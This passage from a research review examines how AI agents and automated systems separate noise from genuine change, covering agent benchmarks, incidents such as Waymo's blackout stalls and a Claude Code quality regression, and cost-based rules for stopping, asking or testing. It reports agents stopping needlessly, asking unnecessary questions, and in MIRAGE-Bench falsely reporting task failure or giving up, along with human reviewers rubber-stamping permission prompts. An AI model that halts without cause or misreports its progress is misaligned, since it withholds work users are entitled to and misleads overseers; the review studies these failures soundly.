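The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier tests by Rana and colleagues, in which the goal changed during a conversation. Agents could have a high overall success rate and still take a long time to adapt or repeat a lot of work, so measuring only final success can miss a slow response to change.

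Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of revision. *DynaRev* (2026) gives web agents new instructions after they complete a stage of the old ones. Some apply only if a condition holds on the website, so the agent has to check for it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives coding agents the same final requirements in three ways: all at the start, a few at a time, or a few at a time with reports of what isn't working. Comparing the first two separates the difficulty of the software from the difficulty of handling changing requirements. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) combines explicit corrections with a problem closer to noise, in which an operation that should have changed something returns an inconclusive reply.

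In all of these tests, the user or the benchmark states the new goal. Real users don't always do so. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people working with a web agent. Participants changed their minds partway through, had their own ideas of what was good enough, and had preferences they didn't think to mention. The agent struggled to backtrack when they did ask for something else. An agent that handles stated revisions perfectly might still be unable to tell whether a user who rejects two good answers is in a hurry or now wants something different.

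### Missed changes and false alarms

These experiments show that agents often miss changes or respond to them badly. They provide much less evidence about whether agents mistake noise for change, because few of them would detect an agent that did this constantly.

*AdaExploreBench* comes close to measuring false alarms. It penalises agents for reporting the wrong changes, but only in episodes where something did change. In episodes without drift, agents describe the rule only at the end, so there is no earlier description to compare it with and no count of imaginary changes. Ye's version without a switch also comes close. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used no reliable tool in 19% of turns there, but it may never have settled on group B, so these turns can't be counted as false alarms.

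Card-sorting tests measure something similar. Players must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. In the study by Namazova and colleagues, Centaur made more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by dropping a correct one. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most of the models it tested made more errors by sticking to an old rule than in other ways, while people showed the opposite pattern. But its measure of needless switching counts only players who drop a rule after at least five correct matches and no negative feedback. No misleading result prompted those switches, so they aren't cases of mistaking noise for change.

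*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested how models handle noise when nothing changes. It gave five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. Each reading had a random error of about 7%, so a high reading could come from a good protein or from luck. On the main set of proteins, simple programmed strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements for re-testing. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often trusted a single reading. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closest to the programmed strategies.

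When the readings were exact, the same three models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats, so noise was not the main reason for the heavy re-testing. Giving them a list of untried proteins reduced the repeats, which suggests that they had run out of new proteins to propose. An agent that repeatedly checks its results is therefore not necessarily accounting for noise.

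*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a game that has both noise and change. The agent collects keys on a grid and leaves through a door. The agent's view of the grid contains errors, its moves sometimes fail, and the conditions shift every 25 steps. With all factors on, the best model won half of its games on the smallest grid. To separate the causes, the researchers varied one factor at a time with the others off, so they never compared a shift in a quiet environment with the same shift in a noisy one. The agent can also see in the game's log when some shifts happen. Each setting had only five games, so a single win changed the win rate by 20 percentage points, and the finding that moderate noise helped some models could easily be chance.

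This is how the main tests compare:

| Test | Varies random noise? | Varies change? | Counts false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye, tool groups | No | Yes, with a no-change control | No |
| *AdaExploreBench* | No | Yes, with a no-change control | No |
| Singh and colleagues, AGNI | No | Yes, but before the run starts | No |
| Karim and Keon, proteins | Yes | No | No |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, grid game | Yes | Yes, but only with the noise switched off | No |

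The bucket game, which tested people, varied noise (the wind) and change (the bird's movement) independently. No published test of language-model agents appears to do this and also count false alarms. That leaves open how often agents stop needlessly, though they clearly sometimes do. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents in a simulated company that tried to open a chat with a different colleague, but the screen didn't change as expected. Some carried on as if it had. Others told the user that the task had failed, or gave up without trying again.

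The gap also affects what a high score means. *AdaExploreBench*'s accuracy score doesn't penalize extra queries, and AGNI counts only whether the agent finishes the task, so an agent could do well on either by treating every oddity as a change. Qwen3-8B's success on ordinary tasks held steady when half of its training tasks were modified ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the ordinary tasks weren't designed to be noisy, and noise is what would make an agent that is too quick to infer a change stop or start again for no reason. A noisier test shouldn't be hard to build. Piray has already run learning algorithms on simulated choices in which each option has its own volatility and noise, and a language model could do the same task through text.

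## What has happened when deployed systems confused noise and change?

Published incidents show the harm that deployed agents can do outside a laboratory when they stop needlessly or miss a change, and how hard it can be to tell afterwards which error occurred. They can't be used to estimate how often either error happens, because operators mostly write about their most serious failures.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

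On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

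According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, workers had to retrieve it.

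Requests like these are harmless when cars need help at different times for different reasons. Suppose 800 cars each send an average of one request every two hours, and ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer one. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute and receive about seven. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once in three months.

Now suppose the lights go out and each car sends the workers a question after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet sends 40 questions a minute, twice what the workers can answer, so a queue builds up. Waiting cars don't send new questions, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are standing still. The other 400 send 20 questions a minute, which the workers can just handle. Half the fleet is then stuck at any moment, and each car waits about 20 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented,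 but any fleet with a fixed number of workers can get stuck this way when one cause affects every car.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, a problem that is hard to fix with a system that treats each car as independent.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One disabled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency warns that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded, and that the effects of the cars are difficult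 to separate from those of the power cut.

The cars' behaviour only loosely fits the definition of needless halting, because a dark signal is a real change, not noise. But the cars already had a rule for dark signals, and Waymo reports that they recognised these signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary, though the record doesn't show how many. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a rate of needless stops, because some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

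The company seems to have made the opposite error. It knew about the power cut by 3 p.m. at the latest, when it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Yet it kept relying on a confirmation system that worked only when requests were rare and unrelated. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

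Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. One dark signal may be a local fault, but dozens of requests from different streets almost certainly mean a power cut, and that pattern is visible only to someone monitoring the whole fleet.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

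Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
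| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so on their account this was a concept shift. One of them chairs the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

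Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether they were. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, from the model wrongly flagging patients with COVID-19, or from both.

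Some of the extra alerts were probably for patients in real danger. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed to move to intensive care or died. But Wong and colleagues note that even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

There is therefore strong evidence that alerts increased, but much weaker evidence that the additional alerts were false. If they were, the nurses got repeated false alarms because the model was relying on an outdated link between symptoms and sepsis.

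The choice of what to monitor also affects how early an alarm comes. In the eight weeks before the first case, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients had an alert on a given day. The share rose above that range one week after the first case, but the total number of alerts did not leave its own range until a week later. An alarm based on the share would have come earlier, though at that point it might have reflected little more than the cancelled operations.

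### A coding agent that got worse

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that it had, and traces the problem to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
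| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but initially found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Neither its internal tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of an operator mistaking change for noise, because the operator itself describes the mistake. The first change fits this description less well, since Anthropic made it deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality, and it underestimated how much users would mind.

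The changes affected different groups of users at different times, which made them harder to detect. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of sessions, and a bug doubles that to 4% for one kind of session that makes up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%. At one false alarm per 1,000 sessions, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 70,000 sessions for a monitor that watches the overall rate. A monitor that watched only the affected kind would need about 870 of those sessions, or 8,700 sessions in total, so it would detect the bug about eight times faster. But someone would have to think of monitoring those sessions separately.

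A large company may see 70,000 sessions quickly, but complaint rates also change for other reasons, such as an influx of new users or a news story, so a rise from 2% to 2.2% could easily go unnoticed. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised to have more employees use the public version and to gradually roll out any changes that might reduce quality.

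Anthropic also had recent evidence that such faults happen. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of three earlier bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. An operator with that history should set a fairly high hazard rate and take a cluster of complaints more seriously. The slow response also did other harm. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies to their complaints.

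### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes to resell and based its offers partly on an algorithm's forecasts. In November 2021 it announced it would close the programme. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021).

In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than the company had modelled as possible. The programme's margins had gone from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow seems to have trusted its model too much after the market had changed. RealTrends (2021) reports that Redfin, a more cautious competitor, started lowering its offers in March, expecting price growth to slow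 over the summer, and that its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price.

However, investors who are suing Zillow offer a different explanation. They allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy homes faster (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, Western District of Washington, 2024). Overpaying by 7% would turn a break-even purchase into a loss of about the size Zillow expected. If the allegation is true, the managers' overrides may be more to blame than the model. No court has yet tested the allegation, and the trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The record shows that Zillow underestimated how wrong its forecasts could be, but it doesn't establish that trust in the algorithm caused the losses.

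### How people learn that automation has become less reliable

In all four cases, people had to decide whether to keep trusting an automated system. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analyses how people make that judgement, using data from three earlier experiments with 240 students.

The students classified ships on a map. After each decision they saw an automated recommendation, found out whether it was correct, and estimated the probability that the next one would be. The automation's reliability changed without warning in most versions of the task:

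- In the first experiment, it was 90% or 60% for 40 ships and then 75% for another 80.
- In the second, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or stayed at 75% throughout.
- In the third, it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest recommendation also had a large effect on their estimates. Strickland and colleagues compared eight models, and the best overall assumed that people keep two running estimates, one slow and one fast, which each move by a fraction of every prediction error. In this model, people normally report the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

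For the group that started with 95% reliability, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 30 percentage points. Suppose someone with these settings believes the automation is 95% reliable and then sees one error. The slow estimate falls to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap is just over the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 62%. If the next recommendation is correct, the gap falls below the threshold and the person returns to the slow estimate, 92%.

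Such a person makes both kinds of mistake. They briefly mistake a single error for a collapse in reliability, but after a real drop, the slow estimate takes about 23 recommendations to move halfway to the new level.

The smallest drop, from 90% to 70%, matches the price tool's change in failure rate. The best possible detector needs about 25 outcomes to notice that change at one false alarm per 1,000, so 40 ships gave the students only a little more evidence than they needed. In this version, 47% of the students whose behaviour clearly fitted one model were best described by a model with no learning. Some may have missed the drop, and others may not have been trying to track reliability.

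People also differed considerably in the other versions, so the average settings describe few of them exactly. The students had only one task and got immediate feedback on every recommendation. An operator who supervises several systems, or who learns only later whether the automation was right, would probably notice a change more slowly.

### Alarms that people stop answering

An alarm is also a form of automation, and people learn how reliable it is. Even when an alarm is useful, most of its alerts can be false if the event it is meant to detect is rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model detected 62% of the cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one.

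If alerts are independent, a nurse who receives ten has about a 21% chance of seeing only false ones. If a change in the patients doubled the number of false alerts, that chance would rise to about 44%. A nurse who then started ignoring alerts would be responding sensibly to experience, but would also miss the true ones.

Coding agents produce a similar problem when they ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50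 requests.

This supports the idea that frequent harmless requests make people less likely to stop a dangerous one, though the evidence has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

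Users pay more attention to some other questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of the difference is that a plan gives people more to disagree with.

### When coding agents stop, and when users stop them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large study of how often agents and their users interrupt the work. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, before automated checks became the default. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping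 in when something looked wrong.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and the number of questions grew faster with complexity than the number of interruptions. These were the most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing information or corrections | 32% |
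| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The last reason users interrupt is to change the task's requirements. If this accounts for 5% of interruptions among both new and experienced users, then new users interrupt to change the requirements in roughly one turn in 400, and experienced users in roughly one in 220. The true rate of task changes must be higher, because users can also change their minds between turns or without telling the agent.

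A suspected change in its tools or surroundings is not among the common reasons the agent stopped on its own. Some stops for that reason may be counted under diagnostic information, but the categories are too broad to tell. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. They acknowledge that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To measure how often it stops needlessly, someone would have to take a sample of these stops and work out what would have happened if the agent had carried on.

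## What should an agent do when it suspects a change?

If an agent thinks there is a 4% chance that its price tool has changed, it should probably keep looking up prices, but perhaps it shouldn't make a large payment that it can't reverse. The right response depends on how likely a change is and how harmful each mistake would be.

### A threshold set by costs

Let *p* be the probability that something has changed. Let *C*_stop be how much worse it is to stop than to carry on if nothing has changed, and *C*_miss how much worse it is to carry on than to stop if something has. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *C*_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_stop, which means when

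*p* > *C*_stop / (*C*_stop + *C*_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that under such a rule it can be best to act as if something improbable were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. Elkan assumes that refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a genuine one costs it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is genuine and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the probability is above 4%.

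With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent's belief that the price tool has changed is 0.35% after a long run of successes, and 1.3%, 4.2%, 11.8% and 28.9% after one to four failures in a row. Here is when it should stop at two cost ratios:

| Cost of a missed change, relative to a needless stop | Threshold | Failures in a row before stopping | Average calls until a needless stop | Average calls to stop once 30% fail |
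|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2% | 2 | 29 | 7 |
| 5 times | 17% | 4 | about 300 | about 20 |

Two failures in a row occur at a rate of once in 110 calls, but the agent stops needlessly more often than that because the failures don't have to be consecutive. At the 2% threshold, a second failure within seven calls of the first is enough to make it stop.

These thresholds apply if the agent decides only once. If it can reconsider after every call, it should require stronger evidence before stopping. Suppose a missed change does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, but the harm builds up evenly over a ten-call job. Carrying on for one more call then risks only 5 times the harm of a needless stop, so the best threshold for stopping at the start of the job is somewhere between 2% and 17%.

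For continuous monitoring, Albert Shiryaev showed in the 1960s that a fixed threshold on *p* is still the best rule if every step of delay adds the same loss and the hazard rate is constant. Halme and Koivunen also describe Vincent Poor's rule for losses that compound. This rule adds a constant to the CUSUM score at every step. If the loss grows by 5% per call, each success subtracts 0.20 from the price tool's score instead of 0.25, so the alarm comes sooner.

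### Why better calibration is not enough

If a perfectly calibrated agent reports a 4.2% chance of a change, it stops because that is above the 2% threshold, and about 96% of such stops turn out to be needless. Stopping is still the right decision, because missing a change is so much worse than stopping needlessly. The agent needs better evidence to make fewer needless stops without missing more changes.

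Calibration prevents some mistakes. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that recalibrating a model's probabilities and then applying the cost-based threshold gives the best decisions possible from those probabilities alone. Poor calibration harms a decision only when it puts a probability on the wrong side of the threshold.

Even after that correction, a loss can remain because cases with the same score may have different true probabilities. For example, a fifth of the agent's 4% reports might follow a maintenance notice, when the true chance of a change is 19%, while for the rest it is 0.25%. The average is 4%, so the agent is calibrated, and it always stops because 4% is above the 2% threshold. Its expected loss per report is 0.96 times the loss from a needless stop. If it stopped only after a notice, that would fall to about 0.26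 times. Recalibration can't achieve this, because 4% is already the correct average.

### Options between carrying on and stopping

An agent often has choices besides stopping or continuing. If a needless stop costs $10 and a missed change costs $50 in bad orders, stopping has the lower expected cost than continuing when the probability of a change is above about 17%.

*The agent can make the action reversible.* If it can cancel the bad orders for $10, a missed change costs no more than a needless stop. The threshold for stopping then rises to 50%, and the agent can carry on until the fifth failure in a row. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly includes the chance to retry after a user's correction in the value of acting.

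An agent that suspects a change should slow down. If it places half as many orders while it watches the tool, it loses half as much before its next decision. A pause also gives a short outage time to end.

*Ask a person.* *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the thresholds for a system that can act either way or refer the case to someone who is always right. When asking is cheap enough to be useful, the system should ask if

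*C*_ask / *C*_miss ≤ *p* < 1 − *C*_ask / *C*_stop

In an example about predicting heart failure, this sends patients with a risk between 5% and 80% to a person. If a question about the price tool costs $5, the agent should ask when *p* is between 10% and 50%, or after three or four failures in a row. After five, it should stop without asking. The formula treats the cost of a question as fixed, but that cost is much higher when hundreds of other agents ask at the same time, as happened during Waymo's power cut.

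### When is a test worth its cost?

The agent could also run a test, such as looking up ten products whose prices it already knows. The *value of information* from a test is

(expected cost of the best choice now) − (expected cost of the best choice after seeing the result)

with the second cost averaged over the possible results. The test is worth running if this value is greater than what the test costs.

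After three failures in a row, *p* is 11.8%. If the agent runs ten test calls, it should stop if at least three fail. That happens 62% of the time if the tool has changed and 7% of the time if it hasn't. If the ten calls cost $1 in total, the agent's options are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop now | $8.82 |
| Carry on | $5.90 |
| Ask a person | $5.00 |
| Run the test, then stop or carry on | $3.88 |

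The test is the best option here, although it misses 38% of changes. It would not be worth its $1 price if the agent were already nearly sure. After a long run of successes, the same ten calls are worth about one cent, because the agent would stop only if at least five of them failed. After seven failures in a row, stopping already has an expected cost of less than $1, so the test would cost more than it could save.

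*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no information value if no answer would change what the agent believes, what it is allowed to do, or how good its options are.

A batch of test calls can also be valuable when a single call is worth nothing. After two failures in a row, one more failed call would raise *p* to only about 12%, so neither result of a single test call would change the agent's decision. Ten calls together are worth about 62 cents, but an agent that looks only one call ahead would never start the test.

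In some systems, every observation costs money. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) describes a rule with two thresholds on the probability that a change has occurred. The lower threshold determines when to pay for data, and the higher one determines when to raise the alarm. The rule is close to optimal when the permitted probability of a false alarm is very small.

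*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of reasoning into language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates possible answers to several questions, estimates how much each question would improve its final choice, and asks the best one if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

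In one condition, which combined guessing an animal (worth 1 point) with diagnosing a disease (worth 10), the method scored 14.14. Asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold scored 11.49 with the best threshold. A confidence threshold ignores that a wrong diagnosis matters more than a wrong animal guess. However, the users' requests were unclear from the start and didn't change partway through, so the results don't show that the method can detect a changed task. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities.

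### Which tools are worth testing?

Piray's two theorems about volatility, noise and exploration rest on a thought experiment. An agent can keep choosing one option or give it up for good in exchange for a fixed salary. The salary at which the agent has no preference equals the option's estimated value, *m*, plus an *exploration bonus* for what the agent might learn.

More noise can't increase the bonus. An agent with clean readings could always add random noise to them and follow any strategy designed for noisy readings, so its best strategy is worth at least as much as the best one available with noisy readings.

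The bonus can't shrink as volatility rises. The more the hidden value moves, the further the next result is likely to shift the agent's estimate, up or down. The agent can benefit from an upward shift by continuing and limit its loss from a downward one by taking the salary, so a wider spread of possible estimates is worth at least as much as a narrower one. Continued movement also creates new uncertainty for later results to resolve.

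If unused options stayed as they were, the agent could simply choose the one with the highest total. Real tools keep changing while nobody uses them, and the exact solution is then usually too hard to compute. Piray therefore derives an approximate rule called CAUSE, for Cause-Aware Uncertainty-Sensitive Exploration. It chooses the option with the highest value of

*m* + ½(*P* + *v*)*S* / √(1 + (π/8)(*P* + *v*)*S*²)

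where

*S* = 2 / ((ln *D* + 1 − *γ*)(1 + √(1 + π*s*/8)))

*D* = ½(1 + √(1 + π*va*²/8))

*a* = 2 / ((1 − *γ*)(1 + √(1 + π*s*/8)))

As before, *P* is the variance of the estimate, *v* the volatility and *s* the noise. *γ* is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. Noise lowers *S*, which lowers the bonus. Volatility raises *P* + *v* but also lowers *S* through *D*, because information about a fast-changing option soon becomes outdated.

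With *γ* = 0.95, *P* = 3 and *v* = 1, the bonus is 0.78 when *s* = 4 and 0.58 when *s* = 100. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives a bonus of 2√(*P* + *v*), which is 4 in both cases.

Piray compared the methods in simulations with four options and 200 choices. The table shows average regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling draws a random value from the agent's belief about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. The Whittle index is a slower numerical method designed for options that change while unused.

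| Method | Both noise and volatility differ | Mainly noise differs | Mainly volatility differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| UCB | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Whittle index | 39.3 | 74.7 | 107.1 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

In the setting where the options differed mainly in noise, Thompson sampling and UCB did worse than never exploring, because they kept trying options even when they learned little from them. Halving UCB's exploration bonus made it perform as well as CAUSE in the other two settings, but not in this one.

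Every method in the table was given the true *v* and *s*. Piray also tested agents that had to estimate them. The stochasticity-blind agent, which attributes extra noise to volatility, explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as the intact agent. The volatility-blind agent explored too little where the options changed fastest. An agent that mistakes noise for change may therefore also test the wrong options.

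### Detecting a change and then adapting

Testing is essential when normal work can't reveal the fault. If a robot's current task doesn't use one of its joints, that joint can weaken without affecting anything the robot observes. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots that must find such faults before they learn what their next task will be. Their method

1. chooses the test movement that should reduce future risk the most for its cost;
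2. compares the response with the responses expected from a healthy part and a faulty one, and updates the probability that each part is faulty;
3. estimates how much strength the part has lost, but only from responses that favour a fault;
4. adjusts the robot's controls to compensate, and calculates a cautious lower estimate of how well it will do each possible task;
5. uses the adjusted controls if that estimate is high enough, and otherwise switches to a safe fallback.

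In simulations with a fixed recovery budget, the method detected 76% of faults, compared with 60% for the next best. Its advantage disappeared for mild faults, whose effects were hard to tell from noise. The method also assumes that only one part fails at a time.

The restriction in step 3 is meant to stop the robot from mistaking noise for damage. With it, the average error in estimated strength was 0.22 rather than 0.27, and 27% of cautious estimates were too high rather than 29%. But the robot also used the fallback 64% of the time rather than 15%, and its overall performance was slightly worse. Such a small gain in reliability justifies that much extra caution only if a failed task would have very serious consequences.

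False alarms matter more when each one triggers relearning. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents to work together, one describing a target and the other moving to it. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, either the reward or the colours of the landmarks changed. Three detectors monitored the agents' scores, with three runs for each kind of change:

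| Detector | Delay after reward change, in episodes | Delay after colour change, in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 to 0.3 |
| Smoothed scores | 104 | 52 | about 300 |
| Speed of change in smoothed scores | 251 | 262 | 8 to 11 |

The detector using smoothed scores looks fastest, but it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before anything changed. Alarms at that rate would have produced similar delays even if they were unrelated to the change. The detector in the last row gave a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delays of around 250 are much better evidence of detection. Even with this detector, agents that started learning again at each alarm would have done so around ten times for no reason. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva left the adaptation itself to future work.

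Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also tested adaptation in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*. A simulated robot arm shared a table with another arm that could switch behaviour without warning, for example from helping to blocking. Detecting the switch reduced later collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode, averaged over the detection methods. Their own method revises its belief about the other arm over about ten steps instead of all at once.

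In longer episodes, this gradual method spent 4.8 steps dangerously close to the other arm, compared with 5.3 for a robot told the exact moment of the switch. Naik and colleagues say this is because the informed robot changed course abruptly and briefly moved into danger. But the results varied by about one step between runs, and a robot with no detection spent 5.0 steps in danger and had slightly fewer collisions than either. The longer test gives little support for gradual revision, or even for detection.

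Adapting also requires finding a new plan that works. Language-model agents can get better at this, as the small model in the AGNI tests did after training on modified tasks.

### Why not adapt all the time?

An agent that always learned quickly wouldn't need to decide whether anything had changed. The trouble is that it would also keep reacting to noise. Suppose the agent tracks the price tool's failure rate with a fixed learning rate, and the true rate stays at 10%:

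| Learning rate | Typical error in the estimate | Calls to move halfway to a new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 percentage points | 34 |
| 0.2 | 10 percentage points | 3 |

At the higher learning rate, a single failure raises the estimated failure rate from 10% to 28%, nearly the rate of the changed tool. The agent might then abandon a tool that has not changed.

Fast learning also discards useful experience. An agent that remembers 1,000 calls to an unchanged tool can estimate the tool's failure rate to within about one percentage point. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate is never more precise than an average of about nine calls. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva warn that overreacting can make agents discard useful knowledge and coordinate badly, although they did not measure either effect. Some evidence comes from the forecasting models that Han, Li and colleagues studied, in which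 continual adaptation usually increased the errors.

The objection is partly right, because an agent should update its beliefs after every result, as the run-length recursion does. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the agent may not need a separate stopping rule. But if it is about to send a payment that it can't recover, it has to decide before the next result arrives. Even an agent that adapts constantly would also need a test to find the weakened robot joint.
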